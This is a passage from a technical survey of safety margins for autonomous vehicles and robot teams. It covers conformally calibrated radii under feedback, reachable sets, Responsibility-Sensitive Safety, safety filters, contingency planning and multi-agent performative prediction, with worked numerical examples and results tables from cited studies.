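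Even when a 90% guarantee holds, the car can break the safety distance in 100 of every 1,000 runs. Engineers would have to collect such batches of runs in simulation, so the guarantee would apply to simulated people. It would hold on the road only if real people react the same way.

Safety after an update and convergence of the radius have different conditions. The radius has converged when the plan it produces needs exactly that radius, much like a performatively stable forecast. If e is the gap between the current radius and this stable one, and η is the sampling error in q, the gap e′ after an update satisfies

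$$e' \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\, e + \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\, \lvert \eta \rvert$$

The factor multiplying e is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. For example, it is 0.5 at κ = 0.2. The quadcopter experiment has κ = 0.6, which makes the factor 3, so the convergence theorem does not apply to that experiment.

The radius converged there anyway because the factor during shrinking is only 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6. If the radius starts above the stable value and q has no sampling error, the radius never drops below that value and therefore only shrinks, so any κ below 1 is enough. The stricter limit matters when a noisy batch makes the radius grow. With κ = 0.6, the radius then rises by 2.5 times the measured shortfall.

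### Fixed plans and feedback

Within an episode, the car in this method follows a fixed sequence of control inputs, so it does not replan when a pedestrian does something unexpected. Replanning would correct some forecast errors, but pedestrians would also react to the new plan, and a bound on their response to one fixed plan does not cover those reactions.

A follow-up, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), extends the radius update to controllers that respond to the current state at every moment. It covers errors in the ego agent's model of its own movement, not the reactions of other agents. The problem is similarly circular, because a larger margin changes where the ego agent goes and therefore which model errors it encounters.

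In one of their examples, a system stays safe in every run while engineers collect data. The engineers calibrate once, calculating a valid 90% margin from those runs, but when the controller uses that margin, the system becomes unsafe in every run. The model predicts the opposite of the controls' actual effect, so a larger margin makes the controller push the system harder toward the boundary.

A second test used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and κ = 0.3. The target was to keep the model error within the margin in 90% of runs. One-time calibration did so in 66.8% of runs, recalibration without an allowance in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. Coverage again did not predict collisions, since none of the three methods hit an obstacle.

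### When other methods guarantee coverage

Three other approaches address behavior that changes with the plan. Binny recalibrates repeatedly until the radius stops changing. Off-policy methods reweight old recordings to resemble runs with the new plan. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adjusts both the size and the shape of the region while the robot moves.

| Method | When coverage holds | Main condition |
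|---|---|---|
| Radius update with allowance | After every update | A known limit on reactions |
| Binny's repeated recalibration | Only at convergence | Reactions weak enough for the radius to settle |
| Off-policy reweighting | For each new plan, averaged over possible calibration sets | Known probability ratios between old and new behavior |
| AdaptNC | On average over a long run | Changes in behavior that fade over time |

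Binny's method starts with no safety radius, calibrates one from the resulting runs, and moves most of the way toward it:

$$r' = (1-\gamma)\, r + \gamma\, q$$

When the radius shrinks, this is the same kind of weighted average that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, with γ = 1/(1 + κ). The methods differ when the radius has to grow. With r = 1 m, q = 1.5 m and γ = 0.8, Binny's next radius is 1.4 m, which is less than the 1.5 m the old plan already needed. The smoothing helps the radius settle but offers no protection before it does.

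The method converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the distribution of paths shifts when the radius changes, and the second is how much the calibrated radius changes when the distribution shifts. Binny argues that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions.

That is reasonable if everyone's path shifts a little, but not if a few people change their decision. Suppose the share of pedestrians who cross rises from 9% to 11%, and each pedestrian who crosses ends up 4.2 m from the forecast. The average path moves by only 2% × 4.2 m = 8.4 cm, but the radius needed for 90% coverage jumps from near zero to 4.2 m. The sensitivity, which is the change in radius divided by the average change in path, is about 50.

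Binny tested the method on simulated vehicles that had to reach a goal within 30 seconds without a collision. In the two-vehicle test, only the ego agent used conformal regions, and the target miss rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle test, all three used them, and the target was 10%. In the table, misses are the share of predictions whose region did not contain the true position.

| Vehicles | Method | Misses | Runs with a collision | Success |
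|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No region | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No region | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

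With three vehicles, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 97.0%. This is a gain of 8.5 percentage points, or 9.6% in relative terms, which matches the reported gain of up to 9.6%. It came from the version that also retrained the forecaster in each round. Repeated calibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration in that setting and still missed its 10% target. Beyond four rounds, the regions began to change again. The convergence condition evidently did not hold there, since it would have made nearby radii move toward the stable point.

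With two vehicles, the gain came from reducing excessive caution. The vehicle calibrated once had no collisions in 200 test runs, but it sometimes got stuck in a standoff and ran out of time. With three vehicles, a single calibration missed 40.4% of true positions, but only 2.3% of runs included a collision, so a developer who looked only at collisions might not notice that the guarantee had failed.

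The first round is also a problem outside a simulator because its planner has no safety radius and collided in 43% of the two-vehicle test runs.

Off-policy reweighting avoids driving with an untested plan, because it uses recordings that already exist. Cherenson and Panagou credit a version for several agents to Kuipers and colleagues. In the simplest form of the idea, the weight is again the new probability divided by the old one, here for a whole run under each policy. If people respond to the same driving in the same way, their part of both probabilities is equal and cancels out:

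$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here o_t is everything the ego agent had observed up to time t, and π gives the probability that a policy chooses the input u_t. This approach can handle pedestrians who suddenly decide to cross, because it doesn't assume that their paths change smoothly. But the old policy must sometimes have chosen the same actions as the new one will. If it had a 50% chance of choosing the new policy's action at each of ten independent decisions, only about one recording in 1,000 would match the new policy at all ten.

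Recordings of human drivers also bring back the problem of hidden types, because o_t leaves out any cue that the sensors missed. Data from a company's own cars avoid this problem because those cars record everything their planners used.

AdaptNC adjusts the size of its region at every step, like the planner in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning Among Dynamic Agents*. It also occasionally fits a new shape around the densest 90% of past errors, giving more weight to recent ones. It then replays recent observations with the new shape to update the size setting, because the old setting no longer suits the region.

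Tumu and colleagues tested this on eight simulated agents that gradually took more distant neighbors into account. The target was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 runs of 6,000 steps each.

| Method | Coverage | Average area of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 3.0% | 0.7 m² |
| Adaptive size | 80.0% | 52.7 m² |
| Adaptive size and shape, without replay | 87.9% | 73.5 m² |
| AdaptNC | 91.6% | 43.6 m² |

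AdaptNC had the best coverage and the smallest region of the three adaptive methods. Its region was still as large as a circle with a radius of 3.7 m, which would block most of a street. The agents changed their behavior on a fixed schedule, not in response to the regions, so the test does not cover feedback between the region's radius and the agents' reactions.

The proof of AdaptNC's long-run guarantee also assumes that the region's shape eventually settles. The shape may never settle if a company keeps changing its planner, because each change may alter how people react.

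## Safety margins that do not depend on the forecast

People may react to a car in ways that no recording contains, but they cannot exceed physical limits such as a pedestrian's top speed. A planner can use those limits instead of a forecast and stay away from every place others could reach, however unlikely they are to go there. It then needs no calibrated probabilities or data from similar streets.

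### Reachable sets

The *reachable set* of another agent contains every position it could occupy at time t. For a pedestrian at position y₀ with top speed w, it is a circle:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = \{\, y : \lVert y - y_0 \rVert \le w\,t \,\}$$

If the pedestrian moves at no more than w = 2 m/s, they can be anywhere within 8 m after 4 seconds. When they start at the kerb, that circle covers two ordinary lanes, so the vehicle may have no room to pass. A conformal tube is usually much smaller because it is allowed to miss a chosen share of paths.

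For vehicles, engineers assume a maximum acceleration instead of a maximum speed. The planner in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the strongest acceleration and braking available to another car to compute the set of positions that car could reach at each time step. It then draws one rectangle around each pair of consecutive sets to cover the moments in between. These sets soon fill the road. Planners can shrink them by removing regions that a car could enter only by breaking traffic rules, as *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains. The guarantee then covers only drivers who obey those rules.

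A planner cannot verify a whole trip this way in advance, because the sets of positions that other road users could reach keep growing with time. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) therefore keeps a verified *fail-safe* path in reserve, such as braking to a stop. In each cycle, it adopts a new plan only if the car will still have a verified fail-safe path in the next cycle. Otherwise, it moves toward the old fail-safe path.

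Gentle fail-safe paths are more comfortable but harder to verify. A car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in 2 seconds, during which the pedestrian's circle grows to a radius of 4 m. At 2 m/s², the car takes 5 seconds to stop and the circle grows to a radius of 10 m.

In the running example, suppose the side of the car will pass 1.5 m from the pedestrian at the kerb. At 2 m/s, the pedestrian could cover that distance in 0.75 seconds. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and must be stationary before any contact, it can pass at no more than 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 m/s (13.5 km/h). This limit is the same whether the chance of crossing is 10% or one in a million, so the car would have to pass everyone who stands near the road this slowly.

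### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Human drivers avoid this problem by assuming that others will behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned such assumptions into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS formalizes five rules:

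1. Keep enough distance to stop behind the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a collision whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

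$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a_acc is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the least it will brake afterward, and b_max is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

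Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the safe gap is about 29 m. The safe gap depends heavily on b_max.

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| No limit | 54 m |

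In the last row, the rear car has to treat every car in front as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Each other vehicle puts its own limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all, so the planner doesn't need a joint forecast of the scene.

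The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter than the formula assumes. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at √(2 × 5 × 5) ≈ 7 m/s. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, explains that they assume both cars will brake when driving toward each other. This assumption fails if the oncoming driver has fallen asleep.

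RSS is also designed only to keep a car from causing accidents. It cannot rule out every collision, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop them from hitting it.

### Overriding the planner only near the boundary

A *safety filter* lets the ordinary planner drive and takes over only when the car is about to lose its last safe option. It needs a function V of the current state that is positive while a safe option remains. For a car at distance d from a point that might be blocked, this could be the distance left over after full braking:

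$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The simplest filter switches to full braking when V reaches zero. In the running example, V starts at 20 m and reaches zero when the car, still travelling at 10 m/s, is 10 m from the pedestrian. If the filter treats the crossing point as blocked whenever someone stands beside it, the car makes an emergency stop for a person who is probably just waiting. If the filter treats the point as blocked only once the person steps into the road, and they do so when the car is 8 m away, V is already −2 m and the car cannot stop in time. A filter leaves the planner free for longer, but its designer must still choose between these two assumptions.

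Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, also describe filters that change the planner's command u_plan as little as possible:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{plan}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,V(x_k)$$

With γ = 0.1, the car may use at most 10% of its remaining margin in each cycle. At 10 m/s and ten cycles a second, driving at constant speed uses 1 m of margin per cycle, so the filter starts to slow the car when V falls to 10 m. The car is then 20 m from the pedestrian and can start braking gently.

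V takes too much computation to find exactly for several interacting vehicles, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate it. *ConDR* (2026) does this for simulated aircraft and quadrotors. A filter that uses this approximation can be wrong about V, just as a forecaster can be wrong about a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues call certifying learned filters an open problem.

### Widening the forecast when a person stops fitting it

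Physical limits treat a person who has walked straight for ten seconds the same as one who is weaving about. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a forecast and let the robot trust it less when the person deviates from it. Their model scores each action u in state x by a value Q, such as how directly it leads to the person's goal. The probability of an action is

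$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde{u})}}$$

If β is high, the forecast is a narrow beam toward the goal. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. Earlier work read β as a measure of the person's rationality, while Fisac and colleagues use it as the robot's confidence in its model. After each observed action, the robot updates its belief b about β with Bayes' rule:

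$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat{\beta}} P(u_t \mid x_t; \hat{\beta})\, b_t(\hat{\beta})}$$

For example, suppose a person can either walk toward the goal (Q = 0) or turn aside (Q = −1), and β is either 3 or 0. The model gives turning aside a probability of 4.7% if β = 3 and 50% if β = 0. The robot starts out 90% sure that β = 3.

| Observed so far | Belief that β = 3 | Forecast chance of a turn at the next step |
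|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 9% |
| One turn | 46% | 29% |
| Two turns | 7% | 47% |

Two surprising steps are enough to widen the forecast. The real system used about ten values of β and gradually discounted old observations so that confidence could recover.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter that had to fly past them, with a collision limit of 1%. They compared the adaptive forecast with forecasts whose confidence was fixed low or high. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, it generally kept a greater distance and arrived sooner with the adaptive forecast. When people headed for an unknown goal, distances were similar, but the quadcopter arrived several seconds sooner with the adaptive forecast.

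Surprisingly, the robot with fixed low confidence also came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive one did. A possible reason is that more uncertainty does not always make a planner with a chance constraint more cautious, because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one place. A forecast spread evenly over a circle of radius 2 m puts 0.7% on a 0.3 m square, the size of the zone the quadcopter had to avoid (before adding a margin for its own flight errors). That is below the 1% limit, so the planner could send the quadcopter straight through.

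*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) avoids this by using β to decide which human actions the robot must guard against, so the reachable set grows when confidence falls. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn a separate set of likely accelerations for each nearby driver and enlarge it whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside it. The set never shrinks, so there is nothing to learn if it starts with every physically possible action. If it starts small, it won't include the driver's first hard braking.

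These methods all add caution only after an agent behaves unusually. If the forecast is that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will wait, the pedestrian's behavior matches it perfectly until the first step into the road.

### One first move for several futures

*Contingency planning* prepares for both futures before the pedestrian moves. The planner computes a separate path for each mode but requires all of them to start with the same moves, up to a branching time t_b. *RACP* (2024) writes the cost as

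$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{branch}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda)$$

where τ is the ego agent's path, λ a mode and p(λ) its forecast probability. In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, every branch must also be free of collisions, however small its probability.

In the running example, the planner needs one branch that drives past and one that stops. At 10 m/s, the car can still follow either branch for 2 seconds, until it is 10 m from the pedestrian. It can postpone the decision by braking gently, at 2 m/s², to 7 m/s. From that speed it stops in 4.9 m, so it has about 3.3 seconds to watch the pedestrian instead of 2. If the pedestrian waits, the car passes about a second later than it would have at full speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 8 m away, the car stops with 3.1 m to spare, whereas at 10 m/s it would have hit them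 at 4.5 m/s. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is less than 4.9 m away, it still cannot stop in time.

The forecast probability affects how smooth each branch is, but the planner must keep a stopping branch whether the chance of crossing is 10% or 0.1%. Contingency planning therefore tolerates poor calibration better than a chance constraint does. This advantage disappears if "crosses" is missing from the list of modes, and *LookOut* (2021) says the approach is safe only if the forecasts are diverse and include unlikely events. Some versions are also less strict about bad outcomes in individual branches. *CoPlanner* (2025), for example, averages the cost over the futures it generates, so good results in most of them can outweigh a bad one.

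Calibration also matters when the planner chooses a branch. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating another driver's decision as settled once its forecast probability passes 95%. Under that rule, if an overconfident forecaster assigns 99.9% probability to a pedestrian waiting, the car drops the branch in which it stops, even though the pedestrian may still cross.

### Collisions and progress in tests

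In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 random merges among three vehicles that reacted to the car. The planners they tested used the same type of learned forecaster in different ways.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the most likely forecast | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
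| One plan that is safe for the four likeliest forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches with a shared start | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

Both planners that considered several futures avoided collisions in all 100 runs, but the one without branches gave up more than three times as often as the one with branches. The planner without branches got stuck at the entrance to a busy intersection.

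At that intersection, the planner estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to become sure enough of what the others would do, but its two preferred paths could share a start for only 0.9 seconds before branching, so it replaced the more ambitious path with a cautious one. A version without this check failed to cross safely.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared a single-forecast planner with a contingency planner in 50 difficult scenes based on recorded traffic, which did not react to the car. Each table entry lists the single-forecast planner's result first.

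| Forecaster | Scenes with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, a large neural network | 12% → 8% | 8.9 → 8.4 m/s |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 16% → 2% | 9.2 → 8.2 m/s |
| Wayformer, another neural network | 14% → 6% | 9.4 → 8.2 m/s |
| Simple physics, no learning | 18% → 4% | 8.9 → 7.9 m/s |
| The true future | 12% → 2% | 9.2 → 8.6 m/s |

The contingency planner avoided most of the collisions and drove 5% to 13% slower. Much of the safety improvement probably comes from other differences between the planners, such as how strictly they enforce distance from other vehicles. In the last row, the forecast is the true future, so there is no uncertainty to hedge against, yet collisions still fell from 12% to 2%.

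In the simple physics row, the contingency planner received six rough guesses about each vehicle's motion, such as constant speed, a slight turn or strong braking. It collided in 4% of scenes, about as rarely as with the learned forecasters, although its overall driving score was lower. Covering the plausible maneuvers may therefore matter more for avoiding collisions than predicting the exact path. However, with 50 scenes, one collision changes the rate by two percentage points.

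Neither study tested a planner that relied only on physical limits. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) gives a single simulated example with connected vehicles. Two vehicles collided when they planned around each other's previous paths. With reachable sets, no vehicles collided, but one stopped before an intersection to avoid the area that another might have entered.

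### The case for and against worst-case limits

The main objection to worst-case limits is that they can bring the vehicle to a standstill. Zheng and colleagues argue that reactive filters tend to do this because they treat a possible interaction as an immediate hazard. A car that stops at every kerb is of little use, and other drivers may overtake it dangerously.

Hard braking also creates a risk behind the car. Suppose a human driver follows at 10 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², the follower needs a gap of about 13 m to avoid hitting it, but if it brakes at 2 m/s², 3.4 m is enough. A filter that waits until the last moment and then brakes fully can therefore replace a possible collision ahead with a more likely one behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, notes that the required responses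 can be harsh. Zoox has had to recall robotaxi software over unexpected hard braking.

Defenders of worst-case limits can answer that a forecast-based margin fails when the forecast does. If the forecaster puts the probability that a pedestrian will cross at 0.1% when it is really 10%, a planner with a 1% risk limit keeps its speed, and nothing in its calculation indicates a problem. An assumed top speed for pedestrians, such as 2 m/s, can be wrong too, since a runner easily exceeds it. But engineers can check that assumption by measuring how fast people move, which is much easier than measuring how often they cross in every kind of scene.

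The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because usable limits come from judgments about what is reasonable. Setting the front car's maximum braking at 8 m/s² in RSS amounts to forecasting that it won't brake harder. The advantage is that anyone can read and dispute this assumption. For a car near pedestrians, the most practical compromise is probably to slow down early and gently, since this shrinks the area it must keep clear and doesn't require an emergency stop.

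### When a fallback is independent

A second safety layer helps most if it fails in different situations from the planner. If a planner fails in 1 of 1,000 dangerous encounters and its fallback fails in 1 of 100, both fail in 1 of 100,000 when the failures are independent. But if half of the planner's failures come from forecast errors that also disable the fallback, both fail in about 1 of 2,000, so the second layer only halves the risk.

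The safety check in *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) depends on a forecast. A language model ranks driving actions, and a reachability check rejects those for which the car has no collision-free path. If no action passes, the car follows a fail-safe path. The check takes the other vehicles' predicted positions as given. The researchers tested it both with the most likely forecast and with sets of possible positions, and they stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate these predictions are. With the most likely forecast, the check proves only that the car avoids the places where the forecaster expects others to be. The onboard layer that verifies Waymo's trajectories may have the same limitation.

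| Fallback | What it relies on | If the forecaster leaves out "crosses" |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability check with the most likely forecast | The forecast path | Approves the same unsafe plan |
| Contingency branch | The list of modes | Has no stopping branch |
| Confidence-aware forecast | A model of the person | Reacts after the person moves |
| Reachability check with physical limits | Measured position and an assumed top speed | Still keeps room to stop |

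An emergency maneuver is independent of the forecast only if its trigger is too. Emergency braking needs no forecast, but if the car brakes only when the forecast risk exceeds a threshold, a forecast that underestimates the risk can keep the car from braking. A trigger based on the pedestrian's measured position avoids this, though the car may brake later.

Even a fallback with no forecaster can share the planner's other inputs. If both assume a dry road, both will brake too late on ice, a problem Zheng and colleagues point out for safety filters in general. Neither will brake for a pedestrian the sensors miss, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system missed something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each system on a manageable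 amount of data, but the calculation fails if heavy rain blinds both at once.

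## Several planners forecasting one another

Many of the vehicles around a robotaxi may soon be robotaxis too, with planners that also rely on learned forecasts. For car A to forecast car B correctly, it then has to account for B's forecast of A, which depends on A's forecast of B, and so on without end.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

Suppose two robotaxis approach each other on a street where parked cars leave room for only one. The table shows how much time each would lose.

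| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 60 s each (one has to reverse) | A loses 0 s, B loses 4 s |
| A yields | A loses 4 s, B loses 0 s | 10 s each (both wait, then try again) |

Let q be the forecast chance that the other car goes. A car that goes loses 60q seconds on average and a car that yields loses 4q + 10(1 − q), so going is better when q is below 10/66, or about 15%.

If both cars run the same software and face mirror-image scenes, they compute the same q. At q = 10%, each forecasts that the other will yield, so both go and meet nose to nose. At q = 90%, each forecasts that the other will go, so both wait. In both cases, the forecasts are wrong, even if the forecaster is well calibrated for human drivers. Small differences in timing and sensor noise will often break the tie, but replanning can restore it, for example if both cars start moving at once, detect each other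 and stop again.

### Equilibrium or a fixed depth of reasoning

One way to end the regress is to solve for an *equilibrium*, a pair of plans x_A and x_B that are each the best response (BR) to the other:

$$x_A = \text{BR}_A(x_B), \qquad x_B = \text{BR}_B(x_A)$$

The narrow gap has three equilibria: A goes and B yields, B goes and A yields, or each car goes at random with probability 15%. The random equilibrium treats both cars alike but works badly. Both cars yield 72% of the time, and each loses about 9 seconds on average, compared with an average of 2 seconds in the other two equilibria.

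A can't determine which equilibrium B's planner will choose just by solving the game. If each planner chooses the one in which its own car goes first, the cars meet in the gap. The planners need a shared rule, such as giving priority to the car going uphill.

The other common solution is to assume a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-0 car ignores the other car and goes. A level-1 car predicts that the other car is level-0, so it yields. A level-2 car predicts that the other car is level-1, so it goes. Two cars at the same level therefore always make the same choice. A level-1 planner may do well among human drivers who usually go, but get stuck whenever it meets a copy of itself, because both yield.

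### Forecasters trained only with copies

Planners can also learn a shared rule by practicing together, but the rule may be arbitrary. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor and can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. A policy trained in *self-play*, that is, with copies of itself, settles on one side. A forecaster trained on those runs predicts that side with near certainty and is right in every test against copies, but it is wrong whenever it meets a robot that learned the opposite side.

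Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that policies from separate self-play runs are often incompatible, while people who reason independently often find compatible ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) addresses this by training a policy π with a partner whose arbitrary choices have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi, \phi(\pi))$$

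Here J is the pair's score, and φ is a random relabeling from the set Φ of the game's symmetries, such as swapping left and right. Suppose a blocked corridor delays each robot by 20 seconds, and passing at a wide spot farther along delays each by 4. When left and right are randomly swapped during training, keeping to either side causes an average delay of 10 seconds, so the robot learns to use the wide spot. A robot trained separately by the same method learns this too.

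The method fails if there are two equally good wide spots, one by the stairs and one by the elevator. They aren't mirror images, so shuffling doesn't rule out either, and two training runs may choose different ones. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal for their formal version of the problem. But this research set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that the formal version doesn't reflect that aim.

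The experiments in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* produced agents that could play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with other AI agents and with people. The researchers had to supply the game's symmetries, which would be harder to list for traffic. The result is only indirect evidence about driving, but it is a reason to distrust a forecaster tested only against its own fleet.

### When several companies retrain

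When a company deploys a new forecaster, its cars drive differently, which changes the data that other companies collect. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends to several players the theory of forecasts that change what they predict. Each player chooses its own parameters, but the distribution of its data depends on everyone's. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, retraining on the current data leaves every player's parameters unchanged. Retraining ignores how a player's own choice shifts the data, so this is usually not a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own parameters.

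Their convergence result has three conditions. A change in the joint parameters moves player i's data distribution by at most γ_i times as much. A change in the data moves the gradient of its loss by at most β_i times as much. With the data held fixed, the game must also be α-strongly monotone, the multiplayer counterpart of strong convexity. If

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\beta_i \gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2} < 1$$

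there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

Suppose n companies forecast whether pedestrians will cross, and pedestrians cross more often when more cars slow down for them. If company i forecasts a probability q_i, the share of pedestrians who cross is 0.08 + 0.3(q₁ + … + q_n). With squared error, ρ is 0.3n.

| Companies | ρ | Share who cross after repeated retraining |
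|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.2 | Rises until everyone crosses |

Each company's influence is the same in every row. So a company that measured only its own effect would find nothing wrong, even when adding the fourth company made the process unstable.

Companies may also be unable to check the condition, because they don't know how the data respond to their decisions. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces β and γ with the sensitivity of the loss gradient to changes in decisions, which players can estimate during retraining. Its algorithm then adjusts the losses until α is large enough for convergence. However, this changes what each forecaster optimizes, which might make a car's forecasts less accurate.

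When joint influence is strong, retraining can become chaotic. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied linear forecasters predicting a shared outcome that moves opposite to their forecasts. The narrow gap is similar, since a car is more likely to go when it forecasts that the other will yield. With small enough learning steps, the forecasters converge. But in some settings, for any fixed step size, adding enough forecasters makes the system chaotic, so that small initial differences grow exponentially.

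In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop all conditions on how people react by accepting a weaker kind of stability. They consider *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a company keeps every model such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generated. The result also holds for several players.

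This guarantee has limited use for safety because it concerns average forecast loss, not collisions. For it to hold, cars would also have to drive with randomly chosen old versions of their software. The convergence rates the paper lists assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

None of this shows whether real fleets would converge. Narang and colleagues used synthetic data and data from ride-hailing platforms, while Zhong and colleagues tested forecasting platforms, oil trading and ride-hailing prices.

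### Safety margins for a team of robots

Robots on the same team can share data instead of guessing about one another. Cherenson and Panagou use this in a November 2026 method. It takes the radius update that includes an allowance for reactions and extends it to teams whose members affect one another's errors.

1. The team carries out a batch of missions with its current margins, and each robot records its largest error in each mission.

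2. Robots exchange messages with their neighbors to find one score per mission for each class of robot, such as drones. If one of five drones may exceed its margin, the score is the fourth-smallest of their five errors.

3. The same kind of messaging finds a high quantile q_c of each class's mission scores.

4. The robots choose new margins r′ that satisfy the following condition for every class c, or return to their cautious starting margins if none exist:

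$$r'_c \ge q_c + \kappa_c\, \lVert r' - r \rVert$$

Here r contains the current margins of all classes, and κ_c limits how much a change in any margin can increase the errors of class c. To find the quantiles, the robots share estimates, counts and individual scores, so no central computer has to collect the full data. The result is a safe upper bound even if the robots stop exchanging estimates early.

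The method counts each mission as one data point, which allows errors within a mission to depend on one another. With a chosen confidence, the probability that enough robots of a given class stay within their margin on the next mission is at least 1 − α. The guarantee for a single robot is weaker. If α is 10% and one robot in five is allowed to exceed its margin, a randomly chosen robot stays within its margin with a probability of at least 0.9 × 4/5 = 72%.

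Cherenson and Panagou simulated three tasks with a 90% coverage target. In one, six drones shared a load, and coverage reached 99.9% for the light-lift class and 96.1% for the heavy-lift class. The drones' average peak position error fell from 10.5 cm without margins to 7.7 cm with them, but their typical error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 cm.

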